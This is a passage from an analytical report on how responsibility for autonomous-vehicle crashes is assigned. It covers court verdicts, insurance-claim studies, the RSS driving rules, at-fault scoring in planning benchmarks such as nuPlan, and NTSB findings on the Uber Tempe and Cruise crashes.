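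Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations in its handling of evidence. According to Electrek, Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. In its August motion, before the sanctions, Tesla had said that the court had rejected the accusation of bad faith and found that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice. Most people injured in a crash can't hire someone to recover data from a car's computer, and without that data they may have no way to contradict the company's account.

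Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia and the two groups above filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, with no ruling reported since those briefs.

The judges could throw out the finding of liability or order a new trial. They could also keep Tesla's 33% share of the fault and cut only the punitive damages. The three states ask, as a fallback, for a cap of three times Tesla's compensatory share, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla has argued for a cap equal to that share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. Neither cap would mean that the court thought Tesla less to blame for the crash.

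### When nobody is driving

If a Level 4 taxi runs a stop sign, no human driver can take two-thirds of the fault, as McGee did, because the passenger isn't driving. Other road users may still share the blame, but the share that would have fallen on the taxi's driver has to fall on a company or on nobody.

The injured person can sue for negligence and argue, for example, that the company maintained the car badly, gave it incompetent remote staff, or sent it out in weather it couldn't handle. She can also bring a product liability claim, which doesn't require her to show carelessness. But she would have to prove a defect, and for driving software that usually takes expert witnesses and access to the code or logs. For a $5,000 injury, the experts would cost more than she could win.

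To get round this problem, Widen and Koopman propose that courts hold the computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer answer for any breach. The claimant would then need to show only that the car drove carelessly, as if a person had been driving. The idea is appealing because other road users have to deal with the car's behavior, but it would also carry over the limits of negligence law, including Hand's excuse for omitting precautions that cost too much.

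Many robotaxi claims will probably never raise these questions, because the company that runs the fleet carries insurance and its insurer pays. Contracts between the software developer, carmaker and fleet owner determine which of them ultimately bears the cost. Some victims may have to go through private arbitration, a risk that Koopman raises, and others may have nobody to argue their side. He gives the example of a pedestrian who has no relevant insurance and whose moderate injuries wouldn't justify a lawyer's time. Unlike an insured driver, this pedestrian has no insurer trying to prove the robotaxi was at fault.

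Traffic tickets raise a simpler version of the same problem. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. California had no equivalent for years, and NBC Bay Area reported that driverless cars there were immune from traffic tickets. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn and had to let it go because there was no driver to cite.

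Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits that driverless fleets need. The notice is an allegation, not a finding of legal fault, and carries no ordinary traffic fine. But it covers violations in which nobody gets hurt, which liability law does not.

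The change also makes old and new records hard to compare. A robotaxi's clean record of moving violations in California before July 2026 is no evidence of lawful driving, because officers had no way to cite the vehicle. For the same reason, a jump in notices afterwards wouldn't show that the driving had got worse.

### Insurance claims as a measure of responsibility

Court findings are too rare and too slow to measure a fleet's responsibility, and most disputes end in settlements in which no one admits fault. Uber, for instance, settled with the husband and daughter of Elaine Herzberg less than two weeks after one of its test cars killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, before any court could divide the fault. An insurance claim is still recorded when the parties settle, and insurers have claims data on millions of human drivers for comparison.

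In two joint studies, Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, used third-party liability claims as a rough stand-in for responsibility. These are claims that other people make against the party they hold responsible. If a van hits a robotaxi stopped at a red light, the claim for the robotaxi's repairs goes to the van's insurer and doesn't count against the robotaxi. Swiss Re built the human benchmark from its own records and adjusted it to the zip codes where Waymo drove, so that the studies wouldn't compare city robotaxis with rural drivers.

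The first study, announced in September 2023 (Waymo 2023), covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, with no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in those two cities plus Los Angeles and Austin, from 2018 through July 2024. NBC Bay Area gives the number of claims and the number that human drivers would probably have faced over the same distance. The last column uses percentages from Waymo (2024) to compare Waymo with newer human-driven cars, many of which have features such as automatic emergency braking.

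| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

This is much stronger evidence than the clean records of Aurora and Tesla. If human drivers would have had 26 injury claims on average, the chance of their having two or fewer by luck is about one in 500 million. The size of the reduction is less certain because there were so few claims. If the benchmark is exact, the data are consistent with a true reduction of about 72% to 99% in injury claims and about 78% to 95% in property-damage claims.

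Newer cars are a tougher and arguably fairer comparison. Someone deciding whether to replace a ten-year-old car might care about the average driver, but a city planning for traffic in 2030 should care more about what new cars can do. Waymo's advantage barely shrinks against them, which suggests that little of it comes from driving modern vehicles.

Waymo says the study provides "robust evidence" that it "had no responsibility in the vast majority" of its collisions. Its vehicles were in 241 collisions over the period, according to NBC Bay Area, so at least 230 led to neither type of claim. Some of those were surely other people's fault. Others may have done too little damage for anyone to file a claim, or involved a Waymo that was 20% responsible in a state where the other driver could recover nothing. The absence of a claim is therefore weaker evidence that Waymo had no responsibility than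 the company suggests.

Human drivers benefit from most of the same gaps. Some of their scrapes also go unreported, and drivers in Austin are subject to the same 51% bar as Waymo's cars there. The comparison between Waymo and human drivers is therefore more reliable than the raw count of claims, though a few differences remain.

One is evidence, because a robotaxi records the crash from every side. Its insurer can use the footage to defeat a false or exaggerated claim that an ordinary driver, with only her word, might have to pay. Some of the gap could therefore reflect better footage rather than better driving. But people may be quicker to claim against a rich technology company than against a neighbor, and the company may pay small claims to avoid bad publicity. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that there are "many reasons for claims payouts outside of responsibility",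 and called claims "not a perfect metric" but a very good one. It's hard to tell whether these effects raise or lower Waymo's claims overall, but they would have to be very large to explain a reduction of around 90%.

Some injury claims could also have arrived after the count. An injured person generally has two years to sue in California, Arizona and Texas, and Waymo published the second study less than five months after its data ended. The first study had only 3.8 million miles, so Waymo probably drove most of the 25.3 million in the last year or so, which left little time for claims from those miles to arrive. Still, it would have taken 24 more injury claims for Waymo to match the human figure.

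The claims can't show, even in principle, the harm that Waymo's cars contributed to without owing anyone money, for example by braking needlessly. They also don't reflect how often a car avoided a crash by dodging another driver's mistake, because that driver would have had to pay for the crash. To measure either effect, researchers need crash rates that include all crashes, regardless of fault.

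Jang's June 2026 paper on how insurers should price driverless fleets, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, still relied on the 25.3-million-mile study. Swiss Re and Waymo don't appear to have published an update. Jang adds that the results are hard to extend. Each software release can change the risk, so claims against the 2023 software may be a poor guide to the 2026 version, and a new city has different roads.

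Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, so the published claims cover only about an eighth of its driving up to then. In July, Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, says insurers still lack credible data on how often automated vehicles cause losses, how severe the losses are and what repairs cost. The group says insurers can't rate automated miles differently from human ones until they have that data.

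## Fault rules built into driving software and its tests

Engineers write fault rules into driving software to keep the car from ever being to blame for a crash, and into its tests to decide which simulated collisions count against the software. Courts and insurers still divide legal fault after a crash, but these rules affect how the software drives. If the rules don't blame the car for some kinds of harmful collision, the software may do less to avoid them on the road.

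### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules of this sort are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop other cars from swerving into it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They describe RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in negligence law.

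They also doubt that mileage can prove a car safe. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would restart the count. This objection depends heavily on the target. On the same figures, showing that a car matches human drivers would take about 30 million miles, and Waymo has driven several times that.

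RSS has five rules, which the paper then turns into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way. A green light doesn't entitle a car to hit another that is stuck in the junction.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

For the first rule, the car has to keep a safe distance from the one ahead. The minimum is

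*d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)*

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- *d*: the gap between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper
- *v_r* and *v_f*: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- *ρ*: the rear car's response time
- *a*: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b_min*: the weakest braking the rear car will then apply
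- *b_max*: the hardest braking it assumes of the front car

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (45 mph), and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 m and the front car covers 25 m, so the safe gap is 56.5 m, or nearly three seconds of driving at that speed. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap would be only about 26 m.

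If the gap gets too short, the rear car must brake at *b_min* or harder after its response time. In RSS, this is a "proper response", and a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b_max*. If every road user obeyed the full set of rules, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the following-distance result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

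Both the proof and the assignment of blame depend on the assumed numbers. If a regulator set *b_max* at 6 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap above would shrink to 48.2 m. A loaded driverless truck that can't brake harder than 4 m/s² could then follow at 50 m. If the truck was speeding up when the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², it could hit that car, and under the model, the car ahead would be at fault for braking too hard. With *b_max* at 8, the truck would be at fault for the same crash because it was following too closely. The paper proposes that regulators choose these values, since very cautious ones would stop traffic from flowing.

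The taxi that brakes for a puff of steam is not at fault under these rules. The following-distance rule lets the front car brake at any rate up to *b_max* without a reason. The driver behind is responsible because he was too close, and courts in many states would presume much the same. The taxi could have avoided the crash by driving on, but the fifth rule doesn't prevent the braking, because software that mistakes steam for an obstacle will calculate that it has to stop. The no-collision proof assumes that the car's sensing is correct. The paper deals with sensing errors separately and aims for at most one fatality per billion hours. The passenger's neck injury would not count against that target.

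### When somebody else creates the danger

The fifth rule in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' model covers crashes that somebody else starts but the car could avoid. It answers the criticism that a model built on responsibility neglects such crashes. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards a driverless one. The driverless car projects the other's path, assuming it will keep drifting, and looks for a way to brake or steer that avoids the collision and ends the danger without breaking its duties to anyone else. If there is one, the car must use it, and if it doesn't, it shares responsibility for the crash.

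This is a good but limited answer, and it makes RSS stricter than many "not at fault" claims. An insurer might put all the blame on the driver who drifted, even if the driverless car had plenty of room to brake.

But the rule has two gaps. It covers only maneuvers that avoid the collision altogether, so it adds nothing when the car could at best make the crash less severe, although the other rules will often make the car brake anyway. It also applies only once the danger exists, and much of what a good driver does to prevent crashes happens before that.

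Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, staring at his phone and edging forward. Under RSS, a car with a green light can pass at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If he steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s (31 mph), the car covers 14 m in a one-second response time, leaving 6 m to brake. Even braking at 8 m/s², it hits him at 10 m/s (22 mph). A driver who had slowed to 10 m/s on noticing him would stop after about 16 m, before reaching him. RSS holds neither driver responsible, even though the first puts the pedestrian in hospital. RSS also lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't jump out in front of it.

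The paper's defense is that a car that guarded against everything would block traffic and confuse other drivers. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up, notes that cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes a journey take 66% longer. It proposes keeping cars out of dangerous situations without slowing them everywhere. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the compromise as a duty to avoid aggressive driving and permission to drive assertively, where the line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

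That is a fair argument against slowing down everywhere, but driving at 10 m/s instead of 14 for 50 m because of one distracted pedestrian adds only about a second and a half. RSS allows this. It is intended as a set of limits for extreme cases, and everyday driving is designed separately. A car that follows RSS can therefore drive much more carefully than the model requires, but its record of "responsible" crashes wouldn't show whether it did.

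Some crashes have no responsible party. In one of the paper's examples, a car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, and the car behind it hits that vehicle. The following driver was allowed to assume that nothing was stopped just ahead of the first car, and the first car didn't hit anything. The authors concede that responsibility is unclear in this case. If crashes are counted only against the responsible driver, this one could go uncounted.

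### The "no at-fault collisions" score

Researchers use shared tests to compare planners, the parts of driving software that choose a car's path and speed. One of the most widely used tests is nuPlan (2023), from the robotaxi company Motional. It draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, *Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). The simulator recreates a scene of up to 15 seconds and lets the planner drive in place of the human.

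The simulator sorts collisions into five groups, and three of them can count as at-fault:

- The car hits something stationary.
- The front of the car hits something moving.
- The car and another road user touch sides while the car is not fully in one lane, for example during a lane change.

nuPlan defines at-fault collisions as those that "should have been prevented if planner performed properly". In practice, the label depends on speeds and positions. A collision never counts as at-fault if the car is stopped or a moving road user hits it from behind. But a planner is "at fault" for hitting a car that cut in front of it, even if a court would blame the other driver.

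The score for each scene is

*score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the graded measures)*

The at-fault multiplier is 0 if the car has an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or more than one with objects like traffic cones. It is 0.5 for a single at-fault collision with such an object, and 1 otherwise. Other multipliers depend on whether the car stays on the road, makes progress and avoids driving into oncoming traffic. The graded measures are time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

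A planner that passes every check, makes 90% of the human driver's progress and gets full marks on everything else would score (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.97. The score would stay at 0.97 if another car ran into the back of the planner's car, but would fall to 0.48 if the planner clipped one cone and to zero if it ran into a car.

Needlessly braking harder than about 4 m/s² fails the comfort test and would lower this score to 0.84, but the penalty is the same whether or not the car behind hits the braking car. The time-to-collision measure adds no penalty, because it ignores vehicles behind. For collisions that do count, nuPlan records how violent each one was, but a gentle bump into a car and a fatal impact both score zero.

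*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, describes a similar rule in a newer benchmark, with the same values of 0, 0.5 and 1. In NAVSIM, the planner commits to one path, and the simulator follows it for four seconds. Side contacts count in any intersection, as well as when the car is in more than one lane.

### Why the tests excuse a car that gets hit

The designers have a good reason for the exemption. Most of the simulated traffic replays recordings and can't react to the planner. If the human driver went through a yellow light and the planner stops for it, the recorded car behind will keep going and rear-end the planner's car, when a real driver would probably have braked. Counting this collision would penalize planners for being more careful than the human in the recording. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues give this reason for nuPlan in *Supplementary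 Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, and the NAVSIM supplement gives it too.

They also admit that the fault rules have limitations. The planner has data only on what the recording car detected, so a vehicle can appear suddenly in front of it and cause a collision it couldn't have prevented. The rules can therefore assign fault to a planner unfairly as well as excuse it.

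Driving software can also use a test's scoring to choose how to drive. Dauner and colleagues' own planner, PDM-Closed, was the core of the entry that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. It generates 15 possible paths and simulates each for four seconds. It then scores them with a close copy of nuPlan's scoring, including the at-fault multiplier, and picks the path with the highest score. The planner therefore doesn't lower a path's score for a collision in which someone hits the car from behind.

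PDM-Closed needs some exemption of this kind because it assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. Without one, it would predict a crash for almost any plan to slow down with a car close behind. But with the exemption, the planner isn't penalized for braking hard in front of a close follower, except for the passengers' discomfort. A fleet that drove this way could have the kind of rear-end crashes that NHTSA found Zoox's hard braking had contributed to.

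### Traffic that can react

The reason for the exemption is much weaker when the other cars can brake. In one version of nuPlan's test, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues say this reduces "false collisions". Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. Both versions use the same scoring rule, so the driving software loses no points for being hit from behind, even when the car behind had a chance to stop.

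Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, go further with BehaviorBench, a benchmark they released in May 2026. It tests planners against eight kinds of traffic, including aggressive and cautious drivers, and only one of the eight replays recordings. They kept nuPlan's categories with a few changes:

| Contact | nuPlan | NAVSIM | BehaviorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
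| The car runs into a vehicle ahead | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Side contact during a lane change | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Side contact in an intersection | Only if the car is not fully in one lane | Counts | Only during a lane change |
| A vehicle hits the moving car from behind | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Only during a lane change |
| A vehicle hits the stopped car from behind | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
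| Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Same rules as for vehicles | Same rules as for vehicles | Always counts |

Koopman recounts a crash in which an oncoming car hit the side of a robotaxi that was turning left. NAVSIM would count this crash against the robotaxi, but nuPlan's written rule would not if the robotaxi had kept within its path through the junction.

BehaviorBench's rules conflict with the original reason for the exemption, which was that replayed road users can't react. The benchmark mostly excuses the planner when a car hits it from behind, even though its cars can react. Its pedestrians and cyclists are still recordings, yet the planner is at fault even if a replayed cyclist rides into its stationary car. There may be a good case for being strict about people who are easily hurt, but that is different from the reason given for the exemption in nuPlan and NAVSIM.

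A crash that isn't the planner's fault can still lower its overall score in BehaviorBench. The simulator ends a run as soon as the car collides with another road user, and a car that hasn't reached its goal scores zero. A planner that is hit from behind before reaching its goal therefore fails the scene, but the failure appears as a missed goal rather than a collision. The at-fault collision rate doesn't include it.

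Counting every collision could change which planner looks safest. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes, planner A has 20 at-fault collisions and 60 others, while planner B has 30 at-fault collisions and 10 others. A has fewer at-fault collisions but twice as many overall, 80 to 40. If the traffic can react and A's 60 not-at-fault collisions come from braking abruptly, B is probably the better driver.

Rankings already depend on other choices in the test, such as how the surrounding cars drive. On BehaviorBench's 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed beat a planner trained by trial and error 63.9 to 58.1 when the other cars followed IDM. When those cars drove aggressively, PDM-Closed lost 55.4 to 58.0. The trained planner learned by driving among copies of itself. In the benchmark's harder scenes, it had almost no at-fault collisions with such copies, but about ten times as many with IDM cars.

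A benchmark with reactive traffic could report all collisions alongside at-fault ones with little extra work, since the simulator already has to detect a collision before assigning fault. The full count would still depend on how well the simulated drivers imitate real ones. IDM drivers never get distracted, so a planner that brakes for no reason would probably be hit less often in the simulator than on a real street.

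## Investigating causes without assigning blame

Courts and insurers decide who is responsible for a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates air, sea, rail, pipeline and road accidents to find out why they happened and how to prevent similar ones. It can't fine anyone, order a recall or award damages.

### How an NTSB investigation runs

NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes the same general stages for every accident. The agency decides whether to investigate, sends people to the scene, gathers facts, analyzes them, adopts a final report and presses for its recommendations. It aims to finish in 12 to 24 months. According to a presentation from UGPTI (2023), a transport research institute in North Dakota, the agency releases a short factual report within 10 days of the accident and puts the evidence in a public docket after about a year,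 and the Board, its small group of presidential appointees, meets to vote on the cause within about two years.

The agency has only about 400 employees, so it relies on outside organizations, including the companies it is investigating. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that these "parties" supply technical experts and check the factual reports for accuracy. They can't send lawyers, and they take no part in the analysis, though they may propose their own findings. They also promise not to withhold relevant information. The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, but investigators would struggle to read a robotaxi's logs without help from the engineers who designed them.

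The final report contains four kinds of conclusion:

- **Findings** are separate conclusions about what happened, including things that played no part.
- **Probable cause** is the Board's main explanation of the accident. It has nothing to do with the probable cause that police need for an arrest.
- **Contributing factors** are other conditions that helped bring the accident about.
- **Recommendations** tell a named company or agency what to change. Nobody has to obey them.

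The Board's rules, as reproduced in PocketLaw's *Nature of investigation*, allow "one or more probable causes". A court applying comparative negligence would divide fault into percentages, but the Board doesn't divide the cause this way.

### Keeping the report out of court

Two rules separate these investigations from decisions about liability. The first, section 831.4 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes them as fact-finding with no opposing sides. Their purpose is not to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity", according to the current text on CustomsMobile.

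The second is a statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), which bars every part of a Board report from evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. If the steam taxi's passenger sued, she couldn't show the jury an NTSB finding that the braking caused her injury.

She could still use much of the evidence behind that finding. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes the Board's report from the investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. Lawyers can get this distinction wrong. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which one side argued that it wanted only the facts in a Board report, but the judge struck the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

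The statute lets a company's engineers admit a design mistake to investigators without giving a plaintiff the Board's conclusion about it to use in court. But it can't stop newspapers or anyone else from reading "probable cause" as "the one to blame".

### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's operator, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

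NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's own logs. In shortened form:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
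| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed how it classified her. As she walked steadily across the road, it treated her as a series of new objects, several of which seemed to be standing still. The software also had no provision for jaywalkers. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never did.

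Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its operators trained for jaywalkers and told investigators they encountered them routinely. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

### The delay in braking

When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because false alarms might otherwise have made its cars brake violently, much as the taxi did for the puff of steam.

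If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have done little to prevent the death. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 43 mph and was about 22 meters from the collision point. The software's limits didn't allow enough braking to avoid the collision, so without the delay the car would only have started slowing gently sooner.

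Suppose Uber had also let it brake to soften a crash. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Uber later raised this limit to 20. With all three changes, and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the impact speed comes out at about 23 mph, which most pedestrians survive. (This ignores the fraction of a second that brakes take to respond.)

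The Volvo's factory braking system might have done even better. Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way of prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so those results are probably somewhat too favorable, but a British test center got broadly similar ones with a real car and a dummy.

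### The operator, the company and the state

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. She had looked towards the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Streaming service records show that a television program was playing on her phone throughout. She denied watching it. According to Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, she said she had been using a messaging app for work.

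Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but seldom checked the footage. In roughly the ten months up to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, retrained nine and fired nine. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

Arizona required no application or safety review for tests with an operator aboard. The state suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test there under the same rules.

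From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents while its software was driving. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber, and in two more a passer-by vandalized it. In the remaining two, an Uber struck a bent post, and an operator hit a parked car while avoiding oncoming traffic. Uber could have presented this record as almost blameless, but nothing in it showed that the software couldn't handle a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

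The Board voted in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019) notes that it adopted the staff's conclusions without amendment. The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The Board listed these contributing factors:

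- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk
- its ineffective oversight of operators
- its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing

Both Uber and the Arizona department had been parties to the investigation, and their help didn't keep them off the list.

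### What the law did with the same crash

In March 2019, by contrast, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled early with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on the company's share of the fault.

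The outcome was not necessarily a legal mistake, because a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and showing that a company managed risk badly may not be enough. But Uber could then record the best-known death in driverless testing as a crash in which no court found its software at fault. Anyone asking whether the software was safe would have learned far more from the NTSB's timeline than from the legal outcome.

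### Did the NTSB blame the operator anyway?

Green, who has worked as an expert witness on human error, agrees with almost everything in the NTSB report except the probable cause, which he calls "astonishing". The investigators themselves explained that people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for rare failures, and Vasquez had completed the same loop more than 70 times without a disaster. Uber had far more time and money than she did to foresee the problem, and it had taken the second person out of the car. Green thinks the NTSB picked the human failure closest in time to the crash.

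He adds that the agency didn't apply that rule consistently. Herzberg's decision to cross and the software's failure were just as close to the impact, but the Board listed her crossing as a contributing factor and left the software out of the causal statement. It did criticize the software in its findings, and "inadequate safety risk assessment" covers Uber's failure to allow for the software's limits. But the probable cause and contributing factors don't mention that the software misclassified her or held back the brakes.

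The NTSB does seem to have a habit of naming human causes. Green cites a review of 27 accident investigations in which the agency named a human cause in 26. Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)* scores eight aviation reports and finds the probable cause was mainly the crew's conduct in about 5.5 of them. In the one clear exception, Board member Robert Sumwalt had objected to a draft that listed the pilot first. Sumwalt also chaired the Tempe meeting, where he called the failures of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics, 2019), but the Board still listed the operator first.

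There is a reasonable case for the NTSB's ordering. Uber's software was experimental and everyone expected it to fail sometimes, so the operator was the main safeguard. Complacency can explain why an operator would look away from the road, but it explains less well why she would stream television against company rules and state law. None of the six recommendations concerned Vasquez. They went to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle agencies, and Uber, as one would expect if the aim was to prevent a repeat.

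Green also argues that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg even while watching the road, so looking away made no difference. This argument is weaker. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver had 1.9 seconds to start braking after the road straightened, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead. That figure appears too low, because the agency seems to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time left before impact at full speed, though a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would at full speed in the same time. Based on the NTSB's figures for distance and grip, the driver had about 2.6 seconds. Some drivers would still have reacted too late to a dark figure where they expected nobody, but many would at least have hit her at a much lower speed.

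But Green is right about the ordering. The rules allow several probable causes, so the Board could have named Uber's poor supervision as one, alongside the operator's distraction. That would have fitted its analysis better and made the report harder to misread as a verdict on the operator alone.

### San Francisco: two harms in one crash

On October 2, 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk in San Francisco against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi.

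The robotaxi had barely begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 mph. It stopped with her underneath. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after some crashes. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

A police officer or insurer looking for one party to blame would probably choose the Nissan's driver. That answer is right about the first impact, but the robotaxi then did harm of its own:

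| | First harm: the Nissan's impact | Second harm: the robotaxi's impact and dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan driver | Hit her and fled | Put her in the robotaxi's path |
| Pedestrian | Crossed against the signal | No separate contribution |
| Cruise robotaxi | No contribution | Hit her, then drove off with her underneath |

The second column should separate the robotaxi hitting the woman from the robotaxi dragging her. Whether it could have avoided hitting her is debatable. Koopman has said that a careful driver would have slowed on seeing a pedestrian in the crosswalk one lane over. The dragging was much more clearly avoidable. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to examine the crash, concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. With that driver in the robotaxi's place, the woman would still have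 been injured by the Nissan, and probably by the second car, but she would not have been dragged.

The label also affected what people heard about the crash. Cruise's early public account described the hit-and-run driver and its own car's braking but left out the dragging. Its first report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order left out the dragging too. Someone who knew only that another driver had caused the initial collision would have had little reason to ask what the robotaxi did next. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

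Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that the cars would stay put after a similar crash. It estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise didn't have to settle how much the Nissan's driver was to blame before recalling the software.

### Where the 94% figure came from

People who promote driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a 2015 NHTSA paper that summarized a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, investigators recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, which was often the last in a chain of failures. They assigned it to a driver in about 94% of crashes, and to vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons in about 2% each.

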